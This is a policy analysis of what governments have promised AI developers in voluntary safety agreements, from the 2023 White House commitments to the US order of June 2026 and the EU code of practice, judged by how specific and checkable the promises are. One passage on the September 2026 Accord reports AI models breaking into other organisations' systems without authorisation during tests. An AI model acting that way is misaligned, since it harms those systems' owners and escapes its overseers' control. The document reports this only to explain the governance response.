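# Government commitments and their credibility in public–private technology governance partnerships

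## What counts as a government commitment, and when is it credible?

In a public–private technology governance partnership, companies test, report on or restrain a technology and a public body gives something in return, often before any law compels either of them. The public body may offer confidentiality, a prompt decision, money, or a promise about future law. A government commitment is a stated undertaking to do or refrain from doing something in exchange for private cooperation. It is credible when others have reason to expect the government to carry it out, because the government has the incentive, authority and means. European authorities made hundreds of such bargains with polluting industries in the 1980s and 1990s, and US agencies have made them with artificial intelligence (AI) developers since 2024.

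A company might let a government test an unreleased AI model for 30 days, the period given in the US executive order of June 2026 on AI and cybersecurity. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a briefing by the lobbying firm BGR. Delay hurts the company when a rival is about to release its own model. Developers also frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from the US standards agency NIST, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs such tests. Evaluators from elsewhere in government may join in. The company may therefore be giving people it did not choose a more dangerous model than the one it plans to sell.

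Before the test, the company needs to know which agencies will have the model, what they are looking for and what happens if it declines. During the test, it needs to know who guards the model and whether an evaluator may pass a finding to a prosecutor, a competitor or a foreign ally. It also needs to know what officials will do if they have not finished on day 30, whether they will share the results, and whether they can use a bad result to delay the release. The order settles little of this. It caps the access period and lists "appropriate" protections, but sets no date by which agencies must give the company an answer (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The detailed framework that officials wrote under the order may fill the gaps, but the White House had still not published it in mid-October 2026 (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*,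 2026).

### Three forms of partnership

A voluntary programme is a scheme that companies may join or leave without breaking the law. Typically a public body writes the standards and each firm decides whether to accept them as written. One example is the EU's Eco-Management and Auditing Scheme, which lets a firm advertise its participation once it has put its sites through an environmental review (Börkey and Lévêque, 1998, *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Protection in the European Union*, a survey for the OECD).

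In a negotiated agreement, the two sides write the terms together. The French environment ministry and the aluminium company Péchiney signed one in 1996, in which Péchiney agreed to cut its energy use per unit of output, measured in carbon dioxide, by 19% between 1990 and 2000. CAISI's testing agreements with AI developers are also negotiated agreements.

In co-regulation, industry helps write or apply the detailed rules under a statute that public authorities can enforce. The EU institutions defined the term in a 2003 agreement on law-making. According to the European Parliament's summary, a legislative act sets the objectives and entrusts recognised parties, such as companies, unions or associations, with achieving them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is a current example, since developers can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

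The form of a partnership affects what a government can promise and how easily it can change the terms. An agency that wrote a voluntary programme by itself can usually revise it without anyone else's agreement. In a negotiated agreement, the other party at least knows the terms and can complain if the government departs from them. Under co-regulation, the legislature has already passed a law, so officials can no longer offer to hold off legislating. Their promises are about how they will apply the law.

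A commitment is voluntary if the law does not require it, but firms may still be under pressure to make it. In the 1990s, Denmark let energy-intensive firms choose between paying the full carbon tax and joining a voluntary scheme with a lower rate. Firms could decline to join, but they knew in advance what that would cost them.

### Six kinds of commitment

| Kind | What the government undertakes | What it could mean in the 30-day test |
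|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Not to regulate, or not to punish | No compulsory licensing while developers take part |
| Protection | To guard secrets, and to shield those who report problems | No leak of the model or its weaknesses to a rival |
| Performance | To meet deadlines and provide a working service | An answer by day 30 |
| Resources | To supply money, staff or threat intelligence | Evaluators who know how real attackers operate |
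| Backstop | To regulate if the scheme fails | A binding test requirement if developers walk away |
| Accountability | To let the public check the bargain | Published terms and a list of participants |

Governments have traditionally committed to restraint. Börkey and Lévêque found that in European environmental agreements, the authorities generally undertook not to introduce a new standard or tax unless industry missed its target. This commitment combines restraint with a regulatory backstop (the binding rule that will apply if voluntary action fails), and the two are in tension. If a ministry rules out legislation too firmly, the backstop becomes hard to believe, but if it keeps a bill ready, firms may wonder how long the restraint will last.

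A promise of restraint can also cover less than it seems to, so a company has to check which powers the government has actually given up. Under a clause in the June order, nothing in its section on frontier models (those at or near the most capable level of the day) authorises compulsory licensing. A contributor to Just Security, an online law journal, pointed out that the president could not lawfully have imposed licensing without a statute anyway. The clause also left his other powers intact, and ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to two models from the developer Anthropic, which took them out of public use (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*).

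Protection is often a use limitation, which bars officials from using information given for one purpose, such as safety analysis, for another, such as punishment. A safe harbour goes further by legally protecting those who meet stated conditions from a defined liability or penalty. Without such protection, a company that tells evaluators about a failed safeguard may be supplying evidence for a case against itself.

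Commitments on performance and resources are debated less, perhaps because they look administrative. Denmark's scheme included grants for 30% of the initial cost of energy-saving projects, and Portugal offered its pulp and paper mills financial help and a timetable for complying with existing rules. The 30-day test also depends on performance and resources, because a promised review date means little if the agency has too few evaluators to start on time.

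Unlike the other commitments, accountability benefits people who took no part in the negotiations. The current US arrangement offers little accountability. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the administration nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even disclose whether a company took part.

### Four tests of credibility

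The credibility of each of these commitments depends on how specific it is, whether others could see a breach, whether those making it have the authority and means to deliver, and what they would lose by breaking it. The same tests apply to threats.

The German climate agreement of 1995–96 contains both a specific commitment and a vague one. After industry pledged to cut its energy use, the federal government announced that it would not introduce ordinances on waste heat or energy audits. Anyone could tell whether it had kept that commitment. The government also undertook to make "the necessary efforts" to have the pledges count at European level, and it is hard to imagine what evidence would prove that it had not. The US order's "appropriate" confidentiality is closer to the vague commitment, at least until somebody publishes the details.

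A breach is easy to see when a government passes a new law, but much harder to see when an official forwards a test result to a colleague in another department. Promises of protection are therefore difficult to verify from outside, even when they are precisely worded. Deadlines fall in between. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported a White House official's statement that the framework was complete by its due date. That meets the deadline, but outsiders cannot judge the quality of a document they have not read. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), raised a related problem. On its reading, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold for models that the framework covers and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch a mistake.

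Officials can make a commitment in good faith and still lack the authority or means to keep it. In May 2026 CAISI had no permanent basis in law, and bills to give it one had not passed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. It had also just lost a director four days into the job, and had already renegotiated its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the new administration's priorities. An official there may have no way to hold a successor to a promise. Carrying out the June order also depends on funding, since the order is "subject to the availability of appropriations".

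Denmark penalized companies heavily for breaking their commitments. A firm that failed to make its agreed investments became liable for the full carbon tax and had to repay the tax it had avoided. Börkey and Lévêque describe no matching penalty for the state. The US order expressly creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A government that breaks a promise can still face embarrassment, an angry legislature, or companies that decline to hand over their next model. But these consequences depend on somebody noticing the breach, so a stiff penalty adds little to a promise whose breach would be hard to detect.

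### Commitment asymmetry

Commitment asymmetry is a difference between partners in how specific, checkable or enforceable their obligations are. It can favour either side.

The state has an advantage over the company because it can change the law, the budget and the people in charge. This advantage grows once evaluators have learned where a model is weak, because the company cannot take that knowledge back. If the government then adds a condition, the company has less bargaining power than it had when it was recruited. Economists call it hold-up when one party changes the terms after the other has made an investment or disclosure that it cannot recover.

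The company knows its product better than any official does, and it can leave. The German agreement called for energy efficiency to improve by an average of 1.2% a year for 1987–2005. Critics cited by Börkey and Lévêque pointed out that efficiency had improved by 1.8% a year from 1970 to 1993, so the government may have given up two ordinances in return for less than industry would have done anyway. Industry's superior knowledge probably does not fully explain this, since the past trend was public and industry had bargaining power too. But a ministry that cannot estimate what firms would do unprompted is badly placed to judge what to ask for in return for not regulating. The government can also be the victim of hold-up, since a bill it shelves in return for cooperation may take years to revive if the companies withdraw.

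On paper, the tighter obligations often fall on the companies. Among the seven EU countries that Börkey and Lévêque compare, the Netherlands stood out, with 90% of its environmental agreements legally binding, against 21% in Belgium, 2% in Germany and none in Italy. The Dutch government achieved this through individual contracts that could make a firm liable in a civil court. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge that the US president and six technology chiefs signed in September 2026, is also lopsided. Every date in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* applies to the companies, such as the 31 December 2026 deadline for hiring an external auditor.

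Some asymmetry in how firmly the partners commit is reasonable, because a firm can sign away many of its rights, while a legislature must keep its power to make law. The asymmetry does more damage when the partner who has to act first has only a vague promise from the other.

### What each side wants from the bargain

Companies mostly want to be able to plan. The Axios newsletter *AI+ Government* described US policy in June 2026 as a series of case-by-case interventions without clear rules, which left the industry with major uncertainty. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, worried that officials who can block a developer's revenue can extract concessions unrelated to safety. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the government's review of its Astra model "productive" and said that such engagement would become more important.

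Governments want room to act on what they learn. If evaluators find that a model can hack into power stations, ministers will not want an earlier promise to prevent them from responding. NIST presented flexibility as a merit of its agreements for this reason, citing the pace of AI progress. The Center for American Progress, though a severe critic of the export controls, accepted that they may have been legitimate and that the executive may need a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, but it wanted that power to be subject to disclosure and judicial review.

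Public-interest critics object that the public is not a party to these commitments. They argue that a promise not to regulate gives away a power that belongs to voters, and that voters have tended to get little in return. The OECD concluded in *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy* that the environmental effectiveness of voluntary schemes is "often questionable". The RSPB, a British conservation charity with an obvious interest in strong wildlife law, complained in *Using regulation as a last resort* (2015) that policymakers had promoted voluntary approaches without any systematic evaluation of how they perform. In AI, critics also fear favouritism. The Center for American Progress imagined an administration that secretly gives one political party early access to a new model and refuses the other.

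These positions conflict most directly over test results, which companies and security agencies want to keep private and critics want to see, and less over rules. The Foundation for American Innovation, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), argued that the voluntary US programme was in practice compulsory pre-approval, and the Center for American Progress, from the other side of American politics, reached much the same view. Being able to read the rules would help both a developer planning a release date and a critic looking for favouritism.

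## What have governments promised AI companies in voluntary safety agreements?

Since 2023, governments have asked AI developers for a lot but promised them rather little in writing. The US executive order of June 2026 offers developers the most, listing protections for those that lend the government an unreleased model. Most of the other documents deal almost entirely with the companies' duties, and the government's part consists of plans to legislate or to cooperate with other states. The White House Accord of September 2026 gives the government no duties.

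### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House set them out in a fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies agreed to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They agreed to guard their unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run a copy. They also agreed to help outsiders find and report flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated content, publish what their systems can and cannot do, study how AI may harm society, and build AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

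In the same fact sheet, the administration said it was writing an executive order, would seek bipartisan legislation, and would work with allies on an international framework. It had already consulted 20 governments about the commitments. The president's budget office would soon publish draft guidance on how federal agencies use AI. Officials would also keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities.

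Of the six kinds of government commitment, the Biden administration offered little more than a backstop. European ministries had usually offered to hold off regulating if industry met its targets, but the administration made no such offer and said it would pursue legislation anyway. It also offered companies no protection for the information they shared. Under the second commitment, a company might tell officials about a dangerous capability, but the fact sheet included no assurance about who would see that information or whether a regulator could act on it.

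Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined in September 2023, but the government's side of the agreement hardly changed. In the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), officials called the commitments a "bridge to government action". Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the July commitments covered only models more powerful than any then released, while from September they covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. A company well behind the leaders could therefore have duties too.

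According to Mondaq's *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards*, the companies' commitments were to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, so their end date depends on the government. The administration made a start in October 2023, when President Biden signed his executive order. Nine months later, agencies reported that they had finished all its 270-day tasks on schedule, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), which also announced Apple's decision to sign the commitments.

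President Trump later rescinded Biden's order. The companies' commitments still stand on paper because, as Wang and colleagues note, the end of the order did not undo them. In October 2026 Congress was still considering a bill on the subject, the FRONTIER Act, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

### Seoul and the British testing deal

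The next set of commitments was international. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) initially listed sixteen companies that had agreed to work towards three safety outcomes. Their main commitment was to publish a framework for managing severe risks from their models.

Governments issued their own documents alongside this list. In the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the leaders of ten countries and the European Union affirmed their dedication to international cooperation on AI. In an annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), they affirmed the importance of coordinating their work on safety science. They also resolved to support future editions of an international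 scientific report on AI risk, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

States made these promises to one another. A developer might benefit if governments agreed on which risks matter, since it would face fewer conflicting requests. But no government owed a company anything in return for publishing its framework on time.

Companies also did not find out whether a law would follow. *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), an article in the trade publication Computer Weekly, reports that the publication asked the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology when it would push for mandatory commitments. The department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". This neither promised companies that the government would hold back from legislating nor made a believable threat that it would legislate.

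At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let the body now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which evaluates frontier models for the British government, test their systems before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had yet to provide that access, according to a Politico report cited by Computer Weekly. The companies may have been stalling, or they may have wanted terms on security, timing and the use of results, since the reported agreement covers only what they would hand over. In either case, the institute could not make them honour their promise of access.

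### CAISI's testing agreements

US officials instead signed agreements with individual developers. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI in June 2025. The memoranda let the institute work directly with the companies' models to assess their risks, according to Wang and colleagues.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, covering evaluation before release, assessment afterwards and joint research. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, so the agreements evidently produce real testing.

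The announcement from NIST contains several things that a developer might count as the government's side of the deal:

- CAISI acts as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI systems. This could spare a company from negotiating separately with every agency that wants to see its model.
- The agreements support information-sharing and voluntary improvements to products, so a developer may learn of a weakness in time to fix it.
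- Testing can take place in classified environments, where evaluators can presumably use knowledge of real threats that they could not take into a company's offices.
- Experts from different agencies give feedback through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes.

All of these concern performance or resources. The announcement mentions no deadline for results, no limit on how agencies may use them and no procedure for a company that thinks an evaluation is wrong. The agreements themselves may well cover some of this, since Google is unlikely to hand over a model without a confidentiality clause. But a developer that has not yet signed cannot tell from the announcement what protection it would get.

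CAISI renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic after new directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. The two companies presumably consented to the new terms and may have preferred them. Even so, a shift in what the government wanted prompted the change, and any company that signs such an agreement takes that risk.

### The executive order of June 2026

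The order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 has more detail on what officials owe a developer, most of it in section 3, on "secure frontier model deployment". Under that section, the Treasury, the Department of War (through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) had 60 days to design a scheme. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, is only one of those they had to consult. A developer that signed with CAISI in May, on the understanding that CAISI was its main contact, learned a month later that other agencies would design a second arrangement. The order does not explain how the two arrangements relate to each other.

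Under clause (a), the agencies must build a classified process for measuring a model's skill at cyber operations such as hacking, and set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models are covered, after consulting other officials. Agencies are to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might learn that its model is covered without learning why.

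Clause (b) calls for a voluntary framework. The agencies had to design it with AI developers, so companies had a chance to influence the terms before anyone asked them to join. The first of the clause's three parts lets a developer ask whether a model it is still building counts as covered. An early answer would help the developer plan, but the clause sets no deadline for answering and provides no way to appeal the answer.

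Under the second part, a developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". People often shorten this to 30 days before release. *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (Morrison Foerster, 2026), a law-firm briefing, has 30 days "before deployment" in its opening summary but gives the fuller wording further down. The difference could matter commercially. If the government has a model for 30 days and selected partners then have it for three weeks, the public waits about seven weeks. The order does not limit the partners' period, although a developer can presumably refuse one that is too long.

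In return, access is subject to six kinds of "appropriate" requirements. Confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements restrict who learns about the model. Cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements guard against theft by hackers or government staff. Intellectual-property protection covers the developer's designs and trade secrets. The sixth kind, requirements on "use", is the closest the order comes to a use limitation. These requirements might prevent an agency from passing a test result to investigators, or might only prevent officials from using the model for unrelated work. The order leaves that choice to the people who wrote the framework.

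The third part lets the developer and the government choose trusted partners together. These might include rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, since Section 2 of the order directs officials to help them obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Early access would let such organisations find and fix weaknesses before criminals get a comparable tool.

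A developer has good reason to want a say in choosing partners, because a powerful model could leak from any of them. Morrison Foerster lists the chance to shape the partner network as a practical advantage of taking part, along with credibility among national security agencies. But the clause requires only that the two sides "collaborate". It contains no criteria for choosing partners and does not specify what happens if officials insist on one that the developer distrusts.

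Morrison Foerster also advises companies that build products on another company's model to watch how the government and developers define trusted partners, since the definition could determine when they receive new versions. These companies have no part in choosing the partners, so a choice made jointly by the government and a developer could reassure the developer but look like favouritism to a customer who has to wait.

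Clause (c) promises restraint on licensing, but it did not prevent the export controls on Anthropic's models later in June. The clause covers only "this section" of the order. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes it more generously, omitting the words "in this section" and stating that "nothing" authorises compulsory licensing. The summary also claims that the administration does not pick winners and losers. The order contains no rule requiring equal treatment, though such a promise would be valuable to a developer whose rival is friendlier with the president.

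The order also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse that would work with industry, on a voluntary basis, to find and confirm software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs. It gave the budget office 30 days to determine whether existing grant programmes had money for people developing AI tools that detect vulnerabilities. An AI developer might benefit from either measure whether or not it submits a model for testing, so both are better seen as general support for cybersecurity than as something offered in exchange for access.

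Officials had completed the framework by 3 August 2026 and planned to discuss it with industry the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. They published no details, so outsiders could not tell whether it still included the six protections.

### The White House Accord

The Accord of 29 September 2026 followed a summer in which several developers admitted losing control of models during tests. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed the Accord with President Trump.

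The signatories agreed to four layers of control. A company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack into systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works and that problems get fixed. An independent external auditor or evaluator should make its own assessment. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board should oversee the arrangements and receive reports from everyone involved.

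Almost every sentence of the White House's four-point AI accord concerns what companies will do. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord as committing each company to these steps "regardless of whether this is required". The president signed it, but the text gives him and his officials no task. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

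The signatories could still infer that the government meant to leave them alone for now, since Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves and the Accord created no new regulatory requirements. But he did not promise to veto a bill or to keep agencies from acting. In 2023 the White House had said that it would pursue legislation. The 2026 Accord says only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time", which makes legislation a weaker backstop but gives companies no firm promise of restraint.

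The absence of government duties matters most where the Accord might expose companies to antitrust liability. The signatories are to meet regularly and set standards together, and competitors who do that risk breaking antitrust law. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs had already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. An obvious protection for a government to offer would be a safe harbour for genuine safety work. The president could not have created one by signing a one-page pledge, but he could have promised to ask Congress for it.

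On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its four leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office. They have 120 days, until around 1 February 2027, to consult companies, consumers, religious organisations and others and report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Whether the government completes this task can be checked, but a report on AI in general need not assess whether anybody has kept to the Accord.

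The choice of leaders could also make companies cautious about what they tell the Force. One leader is the head of the FTC, which enforces consumer-protection and competition law and could investigate a company that disclosed a failed safeguard. A limit on how the government may use such disclosures would help, but Crowell & Moring's account of the Force doesn't mention one.

On 3 December 2026 members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories and agreed dates for some of the steps. According to a White House statement reported by Reuters (CNA, 2026), each company was to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its internal controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it was to have minimum standards for those controls. The companies would also "aim" to have their board committees meet by that date to review compliance. An aim is weaker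 than an obligation, and a company could hire an auditor by the deadline without giving it access to anything important. Still, the dates make compliance easier to check than it was under the Accord's original wording, which had none.

The government did not commit to a matching milestone. It could have promised, for example, to answer an auditor's questions within a month or to tell companies what it would do with the results. Its other contribution to the statement was to join the companies in reassuring the public that recent AI discoveries about cryptography posed no immediate and widespread threat.

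### Checking the companies, and the government

The most thorough check on any of these agreements is the study by Wang and colleagues, which scores 16 companies on the 2023 White House commitments. It splits the eight commitments into 30 indicators taken word for word from the original text, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company scored one point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met the indicator, and zero otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company–indicator pairs and agreed on 363 (76%). The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

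The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, while the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues think the early signatories' existing practices probably suited the commitments better. If so, part of the difference reflects what companies were already doing rather than the effect of signing.

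Protection of model weights had the worst results. Eleven companies scored zero, and even OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft met only two of the three indicators. The paper gives the average as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results, and the individual scores fit the lower figure. Marking AI-generated audio and images had the best average, 92%, but half of the companies passed easily because they made no models that produce either. The other eight averaged 84%.

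A low score may mean that a company did nothing, or that it acted but didn't disclose it. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and companies have a legitimate reason to keep their security measures private, since describing them could help thieves. The study therefore measures what companies have disclosed, which is a fair test of a public promise but may understate what they have done. Some indicators are also vague. For example, the researchers gave Meta the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

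Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored for sharing non-public information with government, both through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. The other 14 companies may have been reluctant, but sharing also requires an official to receive the information and explain how the government will treat it, and the government's 2023 fact sheet provided neither. Wang and colleagues also consider the lack of a mechanism for monitoring the commitments a design flaw. They recommend that future signatories publish a report on their actions, perhaps six months after signing.

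The study grades only companies, as do the earlier scorecards it describes. Ranking Digital Rights has scored technology and telecommunications companies since 2015, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on 100 indicators. The same method would work on a government. A researcher could score the 2023 fact sheet's promise of an executive order, which the administration kept within about three months. The promise to "pursue" legislation would be much harder to score, because almost any effort would satisfy it. The White House did state that agencies had finished their 270-day tasks on time, but this was the government's assessment of its own work.

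*Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* argues that the FTC can enforce the promises companies made in 2023, because it can act against businesses that mislead consumers. The agency judges a statement by the overall impression it leaves on a reasonable consumer, so vague wording is not a complete defence. It has brought hundreds of cases over privacy policies on this basis, most of which ended in settlements. The theory would still need testing on an AI safety pledge, and the article does not present FTC enforcement as a substitute for legislation. Developers have no similar recourse if the government breaks its side of the June order, because nobody can enforce that order in court.

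The table sets the two sides of each arrangement next to each other.

| Instrument | Company duties | State duties | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023–24 | Eight, including testing before release, sharing information on risks and guarding model weights | None owed to the companies; plans for an executive order and legislation | Researchers, from what companies publish; possibly the FTC |
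| UK testing deal, 2023 | Open models to UK AISI before release | None in the reported terms | The institute and the developers |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Publish a framework for managing severe risks | None owed to the companies; cooperation with other states on safety science | Anyone who reads the frameworks |
| CAISI agreements, 2024 and 2026 | Provide models for testing before and after release | Act as main point of contact; support information-sharing and classified testing | CAISI and the developers |
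| Executive order, June 2026 | None unless they join; then up to 30 days' access | Protect the model in six respects; say whether it is covered; choose partners jointly | Agencies and participating developers |
| The Accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, a checking team, an external auditor and a board committee | None in the text | Auditors and board committees that the companies select |

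## What does the state owe when a voluntary code rests on a law?

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, like the American agreements, but it rests on the AI Act, a binding law that the EU adopted in 2024. The Act lets companies rely on the code to show that they comply. It also obliges the European Commission, the EU's executive, to protect their confidential information and to consider their commitments under the code when it sets a fine. The Commission has offered signatories further benefits, including less paperwork and lenient enforcement in the first year, but only in guidance that it can rewrite. California's SB 813, signed in September 2026, is a weaker version of the same approach. It sets up voluntary AI audits but offers developers very little in return for undergoing them.

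### How the EU code came about

Companies can build a general-purpose AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, into many different products. Article 53 of the Act requires anyone supplying such a model in the EU to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Article 55 also requires developers of models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones, to test them, reduce serious risks, secure them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model is this capable if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps.

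These duties are broad, so Article 56 requires the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to encourage codes of practice that fill in the detail. As enacted, the article also allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if no adequate code existed by 2 August 2025.

According to the European Commission's Q&A on the final code, thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office, rather than industry, led the drafting, which began in July 2024. More than 1,400 participants from companies, universities, civil society, rightsholders and national governments took part, and the experts reviewed over 1,600 written submissions. The code has transparency and copyright chapters for all providers, and a safety and security chapter for the few with the most advanced models.

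The code was due in May 2025, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, but the European Commission published it on 10 July, 23 days before the legal duties began to apply. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission asked existing providers to sign before 1 August, the day it published its opinion that the code was adequate. The earliest signatories therefore committed themselves before the Commission had formally confirmed the code's adequacy. They probably took little risk, since the AI Office had chosen the drafters.

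The AI Board, which represents the member states, separately assessed the code and also found it adequate. However, the Commission's opinion left the code subject to monitoring, evaluation and possible adaptation, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules.

By September 2026, 21 organisations had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. On 18 July 2025, Meta announced what Khayat, a French lawyer, called a "categorical refusal", but it still has to obey the Act. Providers outside the code have to explain how their own measures satisfy the law, for example by comparing them with the code's,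 and may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

### What the Commission gives signatories

| What the Commission offers | Legal basis | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| A recognised way to show compliance | Articles 53 and 55 of the Act | Temporary; no guarantee that the Commission will find a signatory compliant |
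| A lighter administrative burden | Guidance only | No stated minimum |
| Cooperation instead of penalties in the first year | Guidance only | Ended on 2 August 2026 |
| Regard for code commitments when setting a fine | Article 101 | No fixed discount |
| Confidentiality | Article 78 | Covers all providers, whether or not they sign |

Recognition is the most valuable of these, though it gives less protection than a safe harbour. Under Article 53, providers may rely on a code only until the EU has a harmonised standard, a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. A company that meets such a standard is legally presumed to comply, but one that follows the code is not. The Commission can therefore accept the code as a sound method and still conclude that a particular signatory has broken the law.

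Article 101 also does not guarantee signatories smaller fines, although Bertuzzi reported that they were expected to receive them. It requires the Commission to take code commitments into account when setting a fine, but does not specify how much they should affect the amount. A company that signed and then ignored its commitments might get no credit.

Article 78 obliges officials to protect trade secrets and source code, to ask only for data they strictly need, and to delete it once they no longer need it. These duties are firmer than the "appropriate" confidentiality in the US order of June 2026. But the confidentiality duty restricts disclosure, so the Commission can still use what a company tells it as evidence against that company.

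The Commission worded its promise of a cooperative first year in two ways. In the Q&A on the final code, it wrote that if signatories did not implement everything at once, the AI Office "will not reproach them for violating the AI Act". In the *General FAQ*, it wrote that the office "will not necessarily" consider them to have broken their commitments. A cautious lawyer would have planned on the weaker version. Neither document is a law, so a company that wanted to enforce the stronger wording would have to argue that it was entitled to rely on a statement on the Commission's website.

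William Fry's *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law-firm briefing, warned that this promise could create a two-tier system, with signatories shielded for a year and everyone else exposed. But non-signatories were less exposed than this suggests. The Commission could not demand information, inspect models or order recalls until 2 August 2026, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, so it had few penalties to spare anyone in the first year. The promise would matter more if the Commission later tried to punish conduct from that year.

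### What the Commission has done with its powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It first used its powers in late August, when it sent two sets of formal questions.

One set concerned copyright and training data. It went to companies that had not published the required summaries and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq counts more than 30 of these companies, while Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, spoke of about 20. This fits the Commission's earlier statement that it would ask more of companies whose methods it did not know.

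The other set concerned safety, and signing the code did not exempt firms from it. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said that the questions went to about ten firms with the most advanced models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both signed every chapter. The Commission had told signatories that it would concentrate on whether they were keeping to the code, but never that it would leave them alone. Still, without a published count of requests to signatories and non-signatories, outsiders can't tell whether the burden on signatories is really lighter.

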